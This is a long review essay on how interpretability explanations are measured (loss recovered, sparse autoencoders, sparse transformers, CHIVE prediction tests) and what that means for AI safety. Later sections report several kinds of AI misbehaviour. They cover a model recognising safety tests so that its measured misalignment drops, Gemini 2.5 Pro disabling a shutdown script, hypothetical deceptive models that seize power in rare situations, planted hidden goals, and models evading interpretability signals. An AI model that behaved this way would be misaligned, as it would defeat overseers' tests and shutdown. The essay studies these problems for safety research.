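In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda argued that sparse autoencoders provide clear evidence of superposition. If a dictionary has 16 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions, and half of those directions are interpretable, then the model seems to represent eight times as many features as dimensions. Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked on the parameter decomposition described above, disagreed, arguing that an interpretable direction need not be a variable the model uses.

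He imagined a network that draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever shape the numbers specify. A sparse autoencoder trained on those later layers would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". Each label would be accurate, but the later layers contain no concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, those layers would draw a unicorn even if the training data contained none.

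The commenter nostalgebraist replied that a language model does a huge number of different things, but only about one at a time. Giving every aspect of every task its own variable would take far more numbers than an activation has, and most combinations would be meaningless, such as an animal's height with the mood of a Latin verb. The variables for any one task are therefore sparse across ordinary text, even if they are all active together during that task. An autoencoder with a limited number of latents might then learn fifty for animal attributes rather than a thousand for individual animals.

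Bushnaq later gave an example that does not depend on the dictionary making the wrong choice. Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a fifty-dimensional part of its activations, and the fifty dimensions correspond to attributes. The activation $a$ in that part can be written in two ways:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction for an animal and $c_i$ is its strength, while $f'_j$ and $c'_j$ are the direction and strength for an attribute. Some circuits look up facts about elephants and take their input from the elephant direction. Others take their input from an attribute direction. For example, one circuit might use furriness to infer that someone with an allergy will react, and another might use size for houses and economies as well as animals.

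For simplicity, suppose the attribute directions are perpendicular, each direction has length 1, and an elephant consists of the fifty attributes in equal amounts. Each attribute then has a coefficient of $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$. The table shows what a diagram of the model would look like with each dictionary.

| Dictionary | Input to a circuit about elephants | Input to a circuit about size |
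|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 link, contributing 1 | 1,000 links, one per animal |
| 50 attributes | 50 links, each contributing 0.02 | 1 link |
| Both, at half strength | 1 link contributing 0.5 and 50 contributing 0.01 | 1 link for half of the input and 1,000 for the rest |

Using both dictionaries at full strength would count the activation twice, and using each at half strength makes every circuit look complicated. So no single dictionary shows all the variables the circuits use.

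Another commenter objected that the attributes are the true units in this example, because the model can't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. Bushnaq agreed that an animal can't be separated from its attributes, but said the elephant direction is still special because particular circuits use it, and a diagram drawn only with attributes would hide those circuits. This seems right, because an explanation has to include the variables that the model's computations depend on, even if one can calculate some of them from others.

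Choosing the wrong dictionary would make the explanation longer, because most circuits would have many small inputs to describe. In the example, it would not lower the loss recovered by the latents, because either dictionary rebuilds the activation perfectly. But a dictionary of familiar animals can only approximate a new combination of attributes, such as the unicorn, which might account for some of the reconstruction error that larger dictionaries fail to remove.

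Sam Marks, another researcher in the discussion, proposed training an autoencoder on a network with random weights to test whether autoencoders merely find patterns in the text. He and his collaborators had done this with the feedforward blocks of Pythia 70M. Most latents from the random network were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token. Latents from the trained model looked much better. Given Heap and colleagues' results on the largest Pythia model, this difference may not extend to bigger networks. The test also doesn't directly address Bushnaq's point, since the 1,000 animals would exist only in a trained model.

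Circuits built from latents tend to have the many small links that Bushnaq's example predicts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report that one earlier method needed thousands of latents and hundreds of thousands of links to explain a behaviour. They also describe the general connections between latents in cross-layer transcoders as noisy, which is why researchers draw attribution graphs for one prompt at a time. Superposition could also cause both problems. The wrong-units account would be much less convincing if methods that start from weights explained models no better than methods that start from activations. So far, parameter decomposition has shown only a mixed advantage over transcoders.

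### Damage from the substitution itself

Nanda described language models in the dialogue as "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complex ways. If so, replacing part of a model with a substitute based on an explanation could disrupt unrelated computations, which would raise the loss even if the explanation were correct. Shlegeris doubted this. Greenblatt raised two options that could test it, retraining the rest of the model or learning a linear function on top of the explanation, but he warned of difficulties.

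Retraining can teach the rest of the model to compensate for the missing part, so a fair test would retrain two models by the same amount, one with the explanation in place and one with the part deleted. Suppose the original loss is 3.19 nats and both modified models start at 3.40. If retraining lowers the loss to 3.25 with the explanation and 3.30 with the deletion, the explanation recovers 0.05 of the 0.11 nats that retraining alone did not recover, or 45%. Its original score of 0% would then have been largely an artefact. If both models instead reach 3.25, the explanation contributes nothing, and the improvement comes from relearning.

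Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether the artefact raises or lowers loss recovered, because deleting a block also gives later layers an unusual input, which can inflate the baseline loss. The compute-equivalent fraction doesn't use that baseline, so any damage from the substitution lowers it.

Some evidence suggests that unusual activations are not the whole problem. The studies that Engels and colleagues cite did not find that reconstruction errors do more damage than equally large changes toward another real activation, as they should if they were harmful mainly because they were unlike anything the model normally encounters. The transcoder in the Pythia experiment also did clearly better with its true latents than with predicted ones. Both versions used the same decoder, so the difference comes from which latents were active and how strongly. But an implausible combination of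 32 latents could still disturb later layers in ways that an incomplete one would not.

### Descriptions that are too short

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to write it down. A short explanation can be accurate if the network does something simple in a roundabout way. If the network stores a lot of unrelated information, any accurate explanation has to contain that information too.

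The feedforward block that Paulo and Belrose replaced has about 4.7 million weights, or 9.4 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. If each of their 32,768 descriptions has 100 characters, and English carries about one bit of information per character, the descriptions contain about 0.4 megabytes, or one twenty-third as much. This rough comparison overstates the information in the block, since many weights could be stored less precisely without harming the model. It also overstates how much the descriptions cover, because the transcoder's decoder supplied another 25 million numbers that no sentence describes.

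Missing information raises the loss. A language model can be used to compress text, and its loss determines the length of the compressed version. The estimated increase in the Pythia experiment, 0.2 nats, adds about 0.29 bits per token. Over Pythia's 300 billion training tokens, that is almost 11 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the block. So a detail that saves only a tiny fraction of a bit per token can still save more space than it takes up in the weights, and training favors storing it because doing so lowers the loss.

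Longer explanations are limited instead by how much people can read and understand. A list of the model's weights is a complete and perfectly accurate explanation, but nobody can understand it. Even short descriptions add up to too much text. If each of the 16 million latents in the GPT-4 autoencoder had a 15-word description, the descriptions would total 240 million words. Reading them at 250 words per minute would take about eight years of full-time work, and they would cover only one point in the network.

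A long explanation might still be useful if people could consult the relevant part, as programmers do with large programs. Greenblatt doubted that this would be enough for safety. He argued in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that even a program that explained everything in understandable variables might behave dangerously because of interactions between parts that each look harmless.

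The evidence that length is the main limit is mixed. Beyond a certain point, more capable writers did not produce better descriptions of latents, but all of them wrote short descriptions. Natural language autoencoders could make their texts about 40% shorter with hardly any loss of accuracy, so at least some descriptions are longer than they need to be. Greenblatt proposed testing the limit directly by writing the best possible English explanations of a few random latents, allowing them to refer to other latents and to statistics of the data, and measuring how much training compute they recover. If a page recovered no more than a sentence, length would not be the main limit.

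### Small networks with better explanations

Some networks are much easier to explain. The three examples below each lack some of the difficulties of a language model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that does modular addition (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of small transformers to prove how accurate the transformers are (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained transformers that a computer can convert into readable code (*Learning Transformer Programs*, 2023).

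| Work | Task | Model | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, Chan and colleagues | Add two numbers modulo 113 | One layer, about 230,000 parameters | A formula explains 95% of the variance in the output scores | Analysis by hand of a network with one skill |
| Gross and colleagues | Find the largest of four numbers | One attention head, about 8,000 parameters | Proven accuracy from nearly 100% to about 80% or less, depending on the proof's length | 102 proof strategies, tested on 151 models |
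| Friedman and colleagues | Sorting, counting, bracket matching, tagging names and classifying text | A few layers | The program reproduces the model exactly | A restricted design, trained from scratch |

In modular addition, the result starts again from 0 after reaching 113, as a clock does after 12. The network turns each number $a$ into the cosine and sine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, for five values of $k$. It then combines the two inputs with identities such as

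$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b)\big) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

and gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \beta_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $\beta_k$ is the weight of each frequency. For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113 and every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, at least some of the cosines are smaller, so the right answer gets the highest score. Removing all other frequencies from the output did not harm the network's performance.

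This is what the long-tail account predicts for a network with one skill, because one formula covers all 12,769 inputs. The example also supports Bushnaq's argument about units. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 113 numbers would be easy to label but would hide the trigonometry, just as latents for animals can hide attributes. The right description uses ten continuously varying numbers per input, usually all active.

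Gross and colleagues measured an explanation by how much it shortened a proof of a transformer's accuracy. Their transformers receive four numbers from 0 to 63, and the attention head attends most strongly to the largest and copies it to the output. The most direct proof runs the transformer on all 16.8 million possible inputs and counts the right answers, which requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof can use the mechanism by calculating how much more strongly the head attends to larger numbers, then showing that in most cases the smaller ones can't change the answer. The number of steps in one such proof grows with $64^3$, about 262,000, instead of $64^4$, and the proof still guaranteed well over 90% accuracy. Proofs shorter than this one guaranteed lower accuracy.

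The missing percentage points are accuracy that the proofs couldn't guarantee, rather than errors by the model. A proof has to allow for the worst case, so it guarantees less wherever the explanation leaves something uncertain. The shortest proofs replaced weight matrices with simple approximations, each of which left a small remainder with no evident pattern. Gross and colleagues call the result "compounding structureless errors", because the proof has to assume that all the remainders could push the output in the wrong direction at once. This strongly supports the description-length account, because even when people understand the main mechanism of a tiny model, the remainder has no short description, and ignoring it weakens the guarantee.

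Transformer programs avoid the problem by preventing the network from learning anything that has no readable form. Each part reads from a few named variables and writes to a new one, and each attention head follows a rule that compares two variables. After training, software translates the network into Python. The Python program performs the same computation as the network, so substituting it loses no performance, and the units are correct by design.

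Training a model to use readable units can reduce its accuracy. Friedman and colleagues report that their models did about as well as standard transformers of comparable size on small tasks, but on the algorithmic ones, accuracy fell behind as the inputs became longer. The method shows that readable units allow perfect recovery where such units are enough for the task, but not that they could support a capable language model, which is where a long tail would matter.

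### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to ordinary language modelling by training transformers on Python code. They forced most of the weights to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 nats when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation.

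These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) with the same overall loss. If the 0.15 nats are the loss on the choice between the two tokens, the circuits recover at least 78% of the model's improvement over a 50:50 guess, which would have a loss of 0.69 nats. This score covers narrow tasks, not Python code in general.

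Gao, Rajaram and colleagues spent about one working day on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, in two steps:

1. In the first feedforward block, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. This value determines which mark the model predicts.

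The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections do something else or nothing important. The circuit that counts nested brackets is less isolated. Its main components have 283 connections, and other parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

The researchers could test the bracket circuit more strictly than a loss score allows. The circuit estimates the depth of a list by averaging a signal from every opening bracket in the text so far. They predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model treat a flat list as nested, and that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The complete model made both errors. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list error, which suggests that they use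 a related mechanism.

These results also bear on the substitution account. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues fixed nearly all of the model at constant values and the small remainder still did the task, so unusual activations don't always ruin a transformer's predictions. However, their search selected circuits that survive this treatment, and they say full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. Drori, who trained similar models, titled a 2026 post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

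The models with sparse weights needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, so even a perfect explanation of one would perform only as well as a dense model trained with 0.1 to 1% of the sparse model's compute. The researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

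They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with small networks, called bridges, that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar change to a variable for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. So some units in the sparse model correspond to something the dense model uses, but these results are preliminary and cover only two tasks.

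### Describing individual weights

The circuits cover tasks that researchers selected. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled nonzero weights from the feedforward blocks and asked when each one matters on ordinary training text. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions that might identify those tokens. They then removed the weight everywhere except where a function $f$ applied. With $\text{CE}_0$ as the original loss, $\text{CE}_f$ as the loss after this partial removal, and $\Delta\text{CE}$ as the increase from removing the weight everywhere, the recovery is

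$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}$$

This is loss recovered for a single weight, and it has to be at least 75%. A function that applied everywhere would always score 100%, so they added two conditions. The function may apply to at most half of all tokens, and restoring the weight only where the function does *not* apply must recover at most 25% of the effect. For example, one weight in the OpenAI model matters on the words "import" and "from", and the function that lists these two words recovered 100%.

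The table shows how many of the sampled weights passed on new text. The right-hand column shows how many passed a stricter test, which required a reliably high average over ten separate samples.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
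| Pythia 70M, web text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the most informative comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Making the weights sparse raised the share of weights with a short description from 1.5% to 9.6%. This supports the wrong-units account, since individual weights are evidently better units in a sparse model than in a dense one. But even with these better units, most weights still had no short description, at least with this method.

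The remaining weights may have descriptions that the method can't express. The functions look only at nearby tokens, and they can't easily recognise a meaning such as "refers to a person" or track whether the text is inside a quotation. Before the stricter test, pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, with more capable models doing better. So the shortfall reflects the quality and form of the explanations as well as the units.

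Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found an example of the problem that the sceptics suspected in the French neuron. One neuron in the OpenAI model is active mainly on numbers, so "detects digits" would be a natural label. Its nine nonzero input weights have separate descriptions, which include single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Someone who knew only the neuron's label would miss these distinctions, although they are easy to put into words.

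These percentages can't be compared with the loss recovered from a whole model. Each test changes one weight and leaves the others intact, so it doesn't measure what would happen if the functions controlled all the weights together. Each function also determines only when its weight is present. The weight's trained value still determines its effect, much as the trained decoder did in the Pythia experiment.

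## What the fraction says about progress in interpretability

People in this debate mostly agree that readable explanations recover very little of a language model's computation, but they disagree about what this implies for progress in interpretability. Some researchers think the field should aim to raise the fraction, and they treat the low scores as a measure of how far it has to go. Others doubt that the fraction means much and judge a method by whether it helps with a practical task.

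### Shlegeris and Greenblatt on "loss explained"

A few months after the causal scrubbing experiments, Shlegeris, who had worked on them, wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. He put the scores for the induction and bracket hypotheses at roughly 20% and 50%, and could not tell whether such explanations were mostly right with some omissions or basically wrong. He would have been inclined to call an explanation correct if it had scored 95%, but with these scores he found it plausible both that the explanations were good enough for safety work and that they were useless.

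He proposed treating the score the way developers treat next-token loss. Developers lower the loss because doing so tends to produce models that people want, not because low loss is valuable in itself, and they confirm this by looking at what the models can do. Researchers could likewise search for explanations with high scores, then check whether those explanations help with something else, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

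By January 2024 he was more pessimistic. He still thought causal scrubbing was by far the most reasonable way to measure an explanation. But he believed nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and he expected nobody would, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed important to him. He was glad the results had persuaded his team to stop working on interpretability. He also suspected that few others had adopted the method because it made their explanations look bad. One respondent pointed out that causal scrubbing had confirmed explanations of several tiny networks, including the one for modular addition, but his claim was about larger models.

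Greenblatt gives the number more weight, arguing that anyone who recovers a high fraction of the loss with an explanation people can truly understand must have done something impressive. The argument is strongest for ordinary text. Nobody can write a program by hand that predicts web pages as well as a language model does, so a readable program that matched the model would have to contain much that people had learned from the model.

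Greenblatt makes an exception for tasks where people already know a good algorithm. A programmer could replace a network that sorts lists with a standard sorting function and recover 100% of the loss without looking inside the network. For such tasks, he wants a test like causal scrubbing, which checks that the parts of the explanation correspond to parts of the network.

### A model that misbehaves once in a million inputs

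A critic of the metric imagined a highly capable AI system that acts as a helpful assistant except in situations where it could seize power. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would explain 100% of the loss on any data without such situations, but people who relied on that explanation would be in great danger.

Including the rare cases in the test data hardly changes the score. Suppose the system misbehaves on one input in a million, and an otherwise perfect explanation adds 20 nats per token to the loss on that input. The average loss rises by 0.00002 nats. If the baseline is 1 nat worse than the original model, the explanation scores 99.998%. A random sample of a million inputs would have a 37% chance of containing no such case.

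The objection assumes that developers use the explanation as a reason to trust the original system. If they ran a program for the harmless assistant instead, the dangerous behaviour would be gone. But nobody expects a readable replacement for a leading model soon, so in practice developers would use the explanation to justify running the original.

One reply was that the score was meant to help establish that an explanation of the model's internals is accurate, not to certify safety directly. People would then read the explanation to look for components such as one that checks whether the system could take over. "It behaves like a helpful assistant" describes only behaviour, so it has no components to read. Another use of the explanation is to treat it as an account of normal operation and raise an alarm whenever the model does something the explanation doesn't cover.

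Another reply was that a deceptive model, as typically described, reasons about whether to deceive on a fairly large share of inputs, including the many on which it decides not to. An explanation that recovered 99.9% of the loss, and that researchers had checked part by part, would then have to cover much of this reasoning. It could still miss a crucial 0.1%, or a backdoor that someone had inserted deliberately. The critic accepted most of this and changed the claim from "isn't a good interpretability metric" to "isn't enough to get guarantees". The revised claim seems right, because a high score on a readable explanation is evidence of understanding, but an average over ordinary text can't rule out behaviour that such text doesn't elicit.

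The sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* thought that even very successful interpretability could provide only limited reassurance. They doubted that it would ever reduce their estimate of the probability of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals, by more than a factor of ten. Someone who started at 20% would still be at about 2%. They thought it could be much easier to show that a model *is* deceptive, because a partial understanding might be enough to construct an input on which the model tries to take over.

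### Nanda and the turn to practical tasks

Nanda had argued in the same dialogue that understanding an important part of a mechanism, or the gist of it, might be enough. He asked whether it would count if an explanation recovered 20 to 60% and led to a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. The sceptics answered that they would welcome this, but because of the jailbreak and not the mediocre score. They also wanted a comparison with simpler ways of finding jailbreaks.

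He said in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he no longer expected to reverse-engineer models fully, but thought that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a useful addition to other safety techniques. This target differs from loss recovered, because a list of the concepts a model is using doesn't determine which token it will predict next.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained some classifiers on an autoencoder's latents and others, linear probes, on the activations themselves, then tested both on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable latents would cope better with unfamiliar prompts. The linear probes did better, and the team gave basic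 research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They looked at several uses for which autoencoders had seemed promising, such as finding spurious correlations and low-quality training data, and found that simple methods without an autoencoder worked about as well. They did not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

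*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that newer autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately and raise the next-token loss less at the same sparsity. However, classifiers built on latents still did not consistently beat the baselines under difficult conditions, and the post warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. An improvement in loss recovered is therefore weak evidence that a method has become more useful, at least over the range that existing autoencoders cover.

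Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out a new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which it came to see as a tactical mistake. It thought a perfect reconstruction would be very valuable but seemed unrealistic, and nobody could say what a smaller error would let people do. The team now recommends "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that resemble problems expected in future ones. It wants researchers to judge even full reverse engineering by its results on these tasks rather than by its approximation error.

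Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts as a direction for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better.

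The direction recovers essentially none of the model's next-token loss, because it doesn't predict anything about ordinary text. But it was enough to show that a safety test had stopped working. The result doesn't explain why the model recognises tests, and Google DeepMind describes the intervention as only a partial fix.

The simplest method sometimes doesn't examine the model's internals. The team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a list of problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it in the prompt that being shut down took absolute priority, it always complied.

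Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. A critic objected that the new approach steers people away from basic science, and argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The DeepMind team is sceptical of long-term bets without milestones and expects most long-term progress to come through shorter, testable steps.

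### Hendrycks on full explanation as the wrong goal

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks the limited results were foreseeable. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) presents his argument that large networks are complex systems whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions. He thinks interpretability should start from high-level patterns, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking individual molecules.

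He also argues that the goal is self-contradictory. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is limited to about a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, the model could probably have been far smaller. Compressing the model to its core features discards the edge cases, where the risks often lie.

His remaining argument is interpretability's track record. In one case, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model took months to find components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

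The point about edge cases fits the evidence for a long tail of small mechanisms. But few defenders of the field would accept that an explanation must fit in a paragraph. One description of complete success from the wider debate allows an explanation a thousandth of the model's size. For a model with a trillion parameters, this would be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, and people would consult the relevant parts. It is doubtful that anyone could write such an explanation, but its length doesn't make the idea contradictory.

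Hendrycks prefers representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. These patterns are also compressed accounts of the model and could miss the same edge cases, but researchers can test them directly on the behaviour they want to change. That is a reason to judge methods by practical tests, including mechanistic ones.

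### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained transformers with sparse weights, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025. He compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing messages, where each experiment gives a little information and the overall picture can mislead. Mechanistic understanding would be like using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ from current models, and argues that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

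Gao wants to keep the strict measures, and the tests he recommends include causal scrubbing and the kind of substitution Paulo and Belrose tried. He reports that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He sees progress as doing well on increasingly strict tests. But a result on a harder test looks no more impressive than an earlier result on an easier one, so researchers have little incentive to use harder tests, and he thinks the field should reward rigour more.

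Gao takes the zero to mean that the field has a demanding test it can't yet pass, whereas Shlegeris had concluded from similarly poor results that faithful explanations were out of reach. The measure can't settle this disagreement, because it gives every method zero and so doesn't distinguish a method that is nearly good enough from one that never will be. More lenient measures do show some progress. For example, parameter decomposition kept the equivalent of 12% of a small model's training compute across the whole network, although without descriptions.

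Gao next aims to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, a 2018 model. He hopes researchers would learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He concedes that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits, and that full understanding may be impossible.

One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the system that might invalidate the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it was only to be more reliable than simpler methods, but still wanted some researchers to pursue the approach because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems. A supporter added that optimising a model against an interpretability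 signal rewards the model for evading that signal, and that understanding the cause of a problem might let developers fix it without creating this incentive.

Others share the goal, but some have a commercial interest in it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay that working out how models think seems overridingly important, and hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. Goodfire, an interpretability company, writes in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that it believes people can engineer leading AI systems to be understandable. It cites the circuits and the structure in activations that researchers have already found, but these discoveries, like the French neuron, are evidence only that structure exists.

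### Finding a hidden behaviour

Auditing games test interpretability on a task that requires some understanding. One team fine-tunes a model to have a secret, such as a hidden goal, and another team or an AI agent tries to discover it. Because researchers planted the secret, they know the right answer and can measure whether a tool helps compared with working without one.

Interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, have clearly helped in several of these games. In the "taboo" game, the model must not reveal a secret word. One successful strategy for finding the word is to look at which concepts are active just as the model begins its answer and pick out those that appear nowhere in the conversation. In a game with a hidden objective, however, searching by meaning was a strong baseline, so the autoencoder's success was less impressive than it had seemed.

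Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, explain that narrow fine-tuning tends to leave traces throughout a model's activations, and that these traces stand out because they are unrelated to the prompt. When a model does something strange without such training, the cause is usually in the prompt, where it doesn't stand out. How well a tool performs can depend heavily on how researchers trained the model.

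### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Karvonen and colleagues therefore built a test from behaviours that nobody had planted. They call the method CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits:

1. Run a model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a language model look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and write a yes-or-no question that defines it.
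3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 experiments, running the model 30 times on each version, to find out what causes the behaviour.
4. Have another language model judge how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range for a function in a user's code in 26 of 30 responses. The function, `randomNum(max, min)`, multiplies a random number by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. The parameter names apparently caused the mistake, because Gemma made it in only 1 of 30 responses when the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

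Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. Removing vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases left 1,294 claims about Gemma. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiment, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Other predictors could also make up to five queries to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: a sparse autoencoder with descriptions of its latents, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

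The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
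| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. Opus did not benefit from more queries, more tokens, or an overnight search for better instructions. The result was the same when the model under study was Qwen3-8B.

The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. In one case, Gemma had copied the Twitch channel name "xqc" from the settings of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the setting would make no difference.

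The main problem seems to be that the descriptions named the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. Only three of the 479 true claims came with a description saying that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the estimates based on the conversation alone raised the AUROC by just 0.001, because the predictor could already get nearly all the useful information from the conversation.

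The result is consistent with a near-zero fraction. If an explanation reproduced a model's computation, running it on the edited prompt would predict the effect of the edit almost perfectly. Running the model itself would too, so Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change anything. None of the tools they tested comes close to such an explanation, so their result is little evidence of how useful a faithful one would be. It does show that a good reconstruction score doesn't ensure that an explanation helps predict behavior. Natural language autoencoders had high reconstruction scores on Claude models, yet one of the same kind did not help anyone predict what Gemma would do.

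Interpretability tools could still be valuable for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by describing four strange behaviours to two older Claude models and asking for five possible causes of each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already found the causes with natural language autoencoders, but the prompts described only the behaviours. Each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to settle the question, and a correct guess is easier to recognise once the cause is known than to act on when it is one of several.

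Anthropic uses such tools to assess new models before release. In their summary for the company, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on the tools' output are only suggestive. Release reports often describe what a model "believed" or "knew" when it misbehaved, but rarely compare this with what a reader could learn from the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools worthwhile, because no other method provides evidence about internal states, and more sophisticated misbehaviour might be represented more clearly than a coding mistake.

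Models can also learn to predict the effects of edits without any explanation of their internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen models on thousands of CHIVE's results, and the trained models predicted their own behaviour in new cases about as well as Opus did. A different model trained on the same results did equally well, so access to its own internals gave the Qwen model no evident advantage. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later used CHIVE to generate training data from another model, Qwen3.6-27B.

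### One relevant feature

Researchers can find something valuable and still get a score near zero, because the score is based on the average loss over all tokens. Suppose a latent is active on one token in a thousand, and ablating it adds 1 nat to the loss on those tokens. A perfect explanation of this latent accounts for 0.001 nats of the average loss. If the baseline is 1 nat worse than the original model, that is a score of 0.1%, even if the latent represents exactly what a safety team is looking for. Averaging can also hide a rare danger when the score is nearly 100%.

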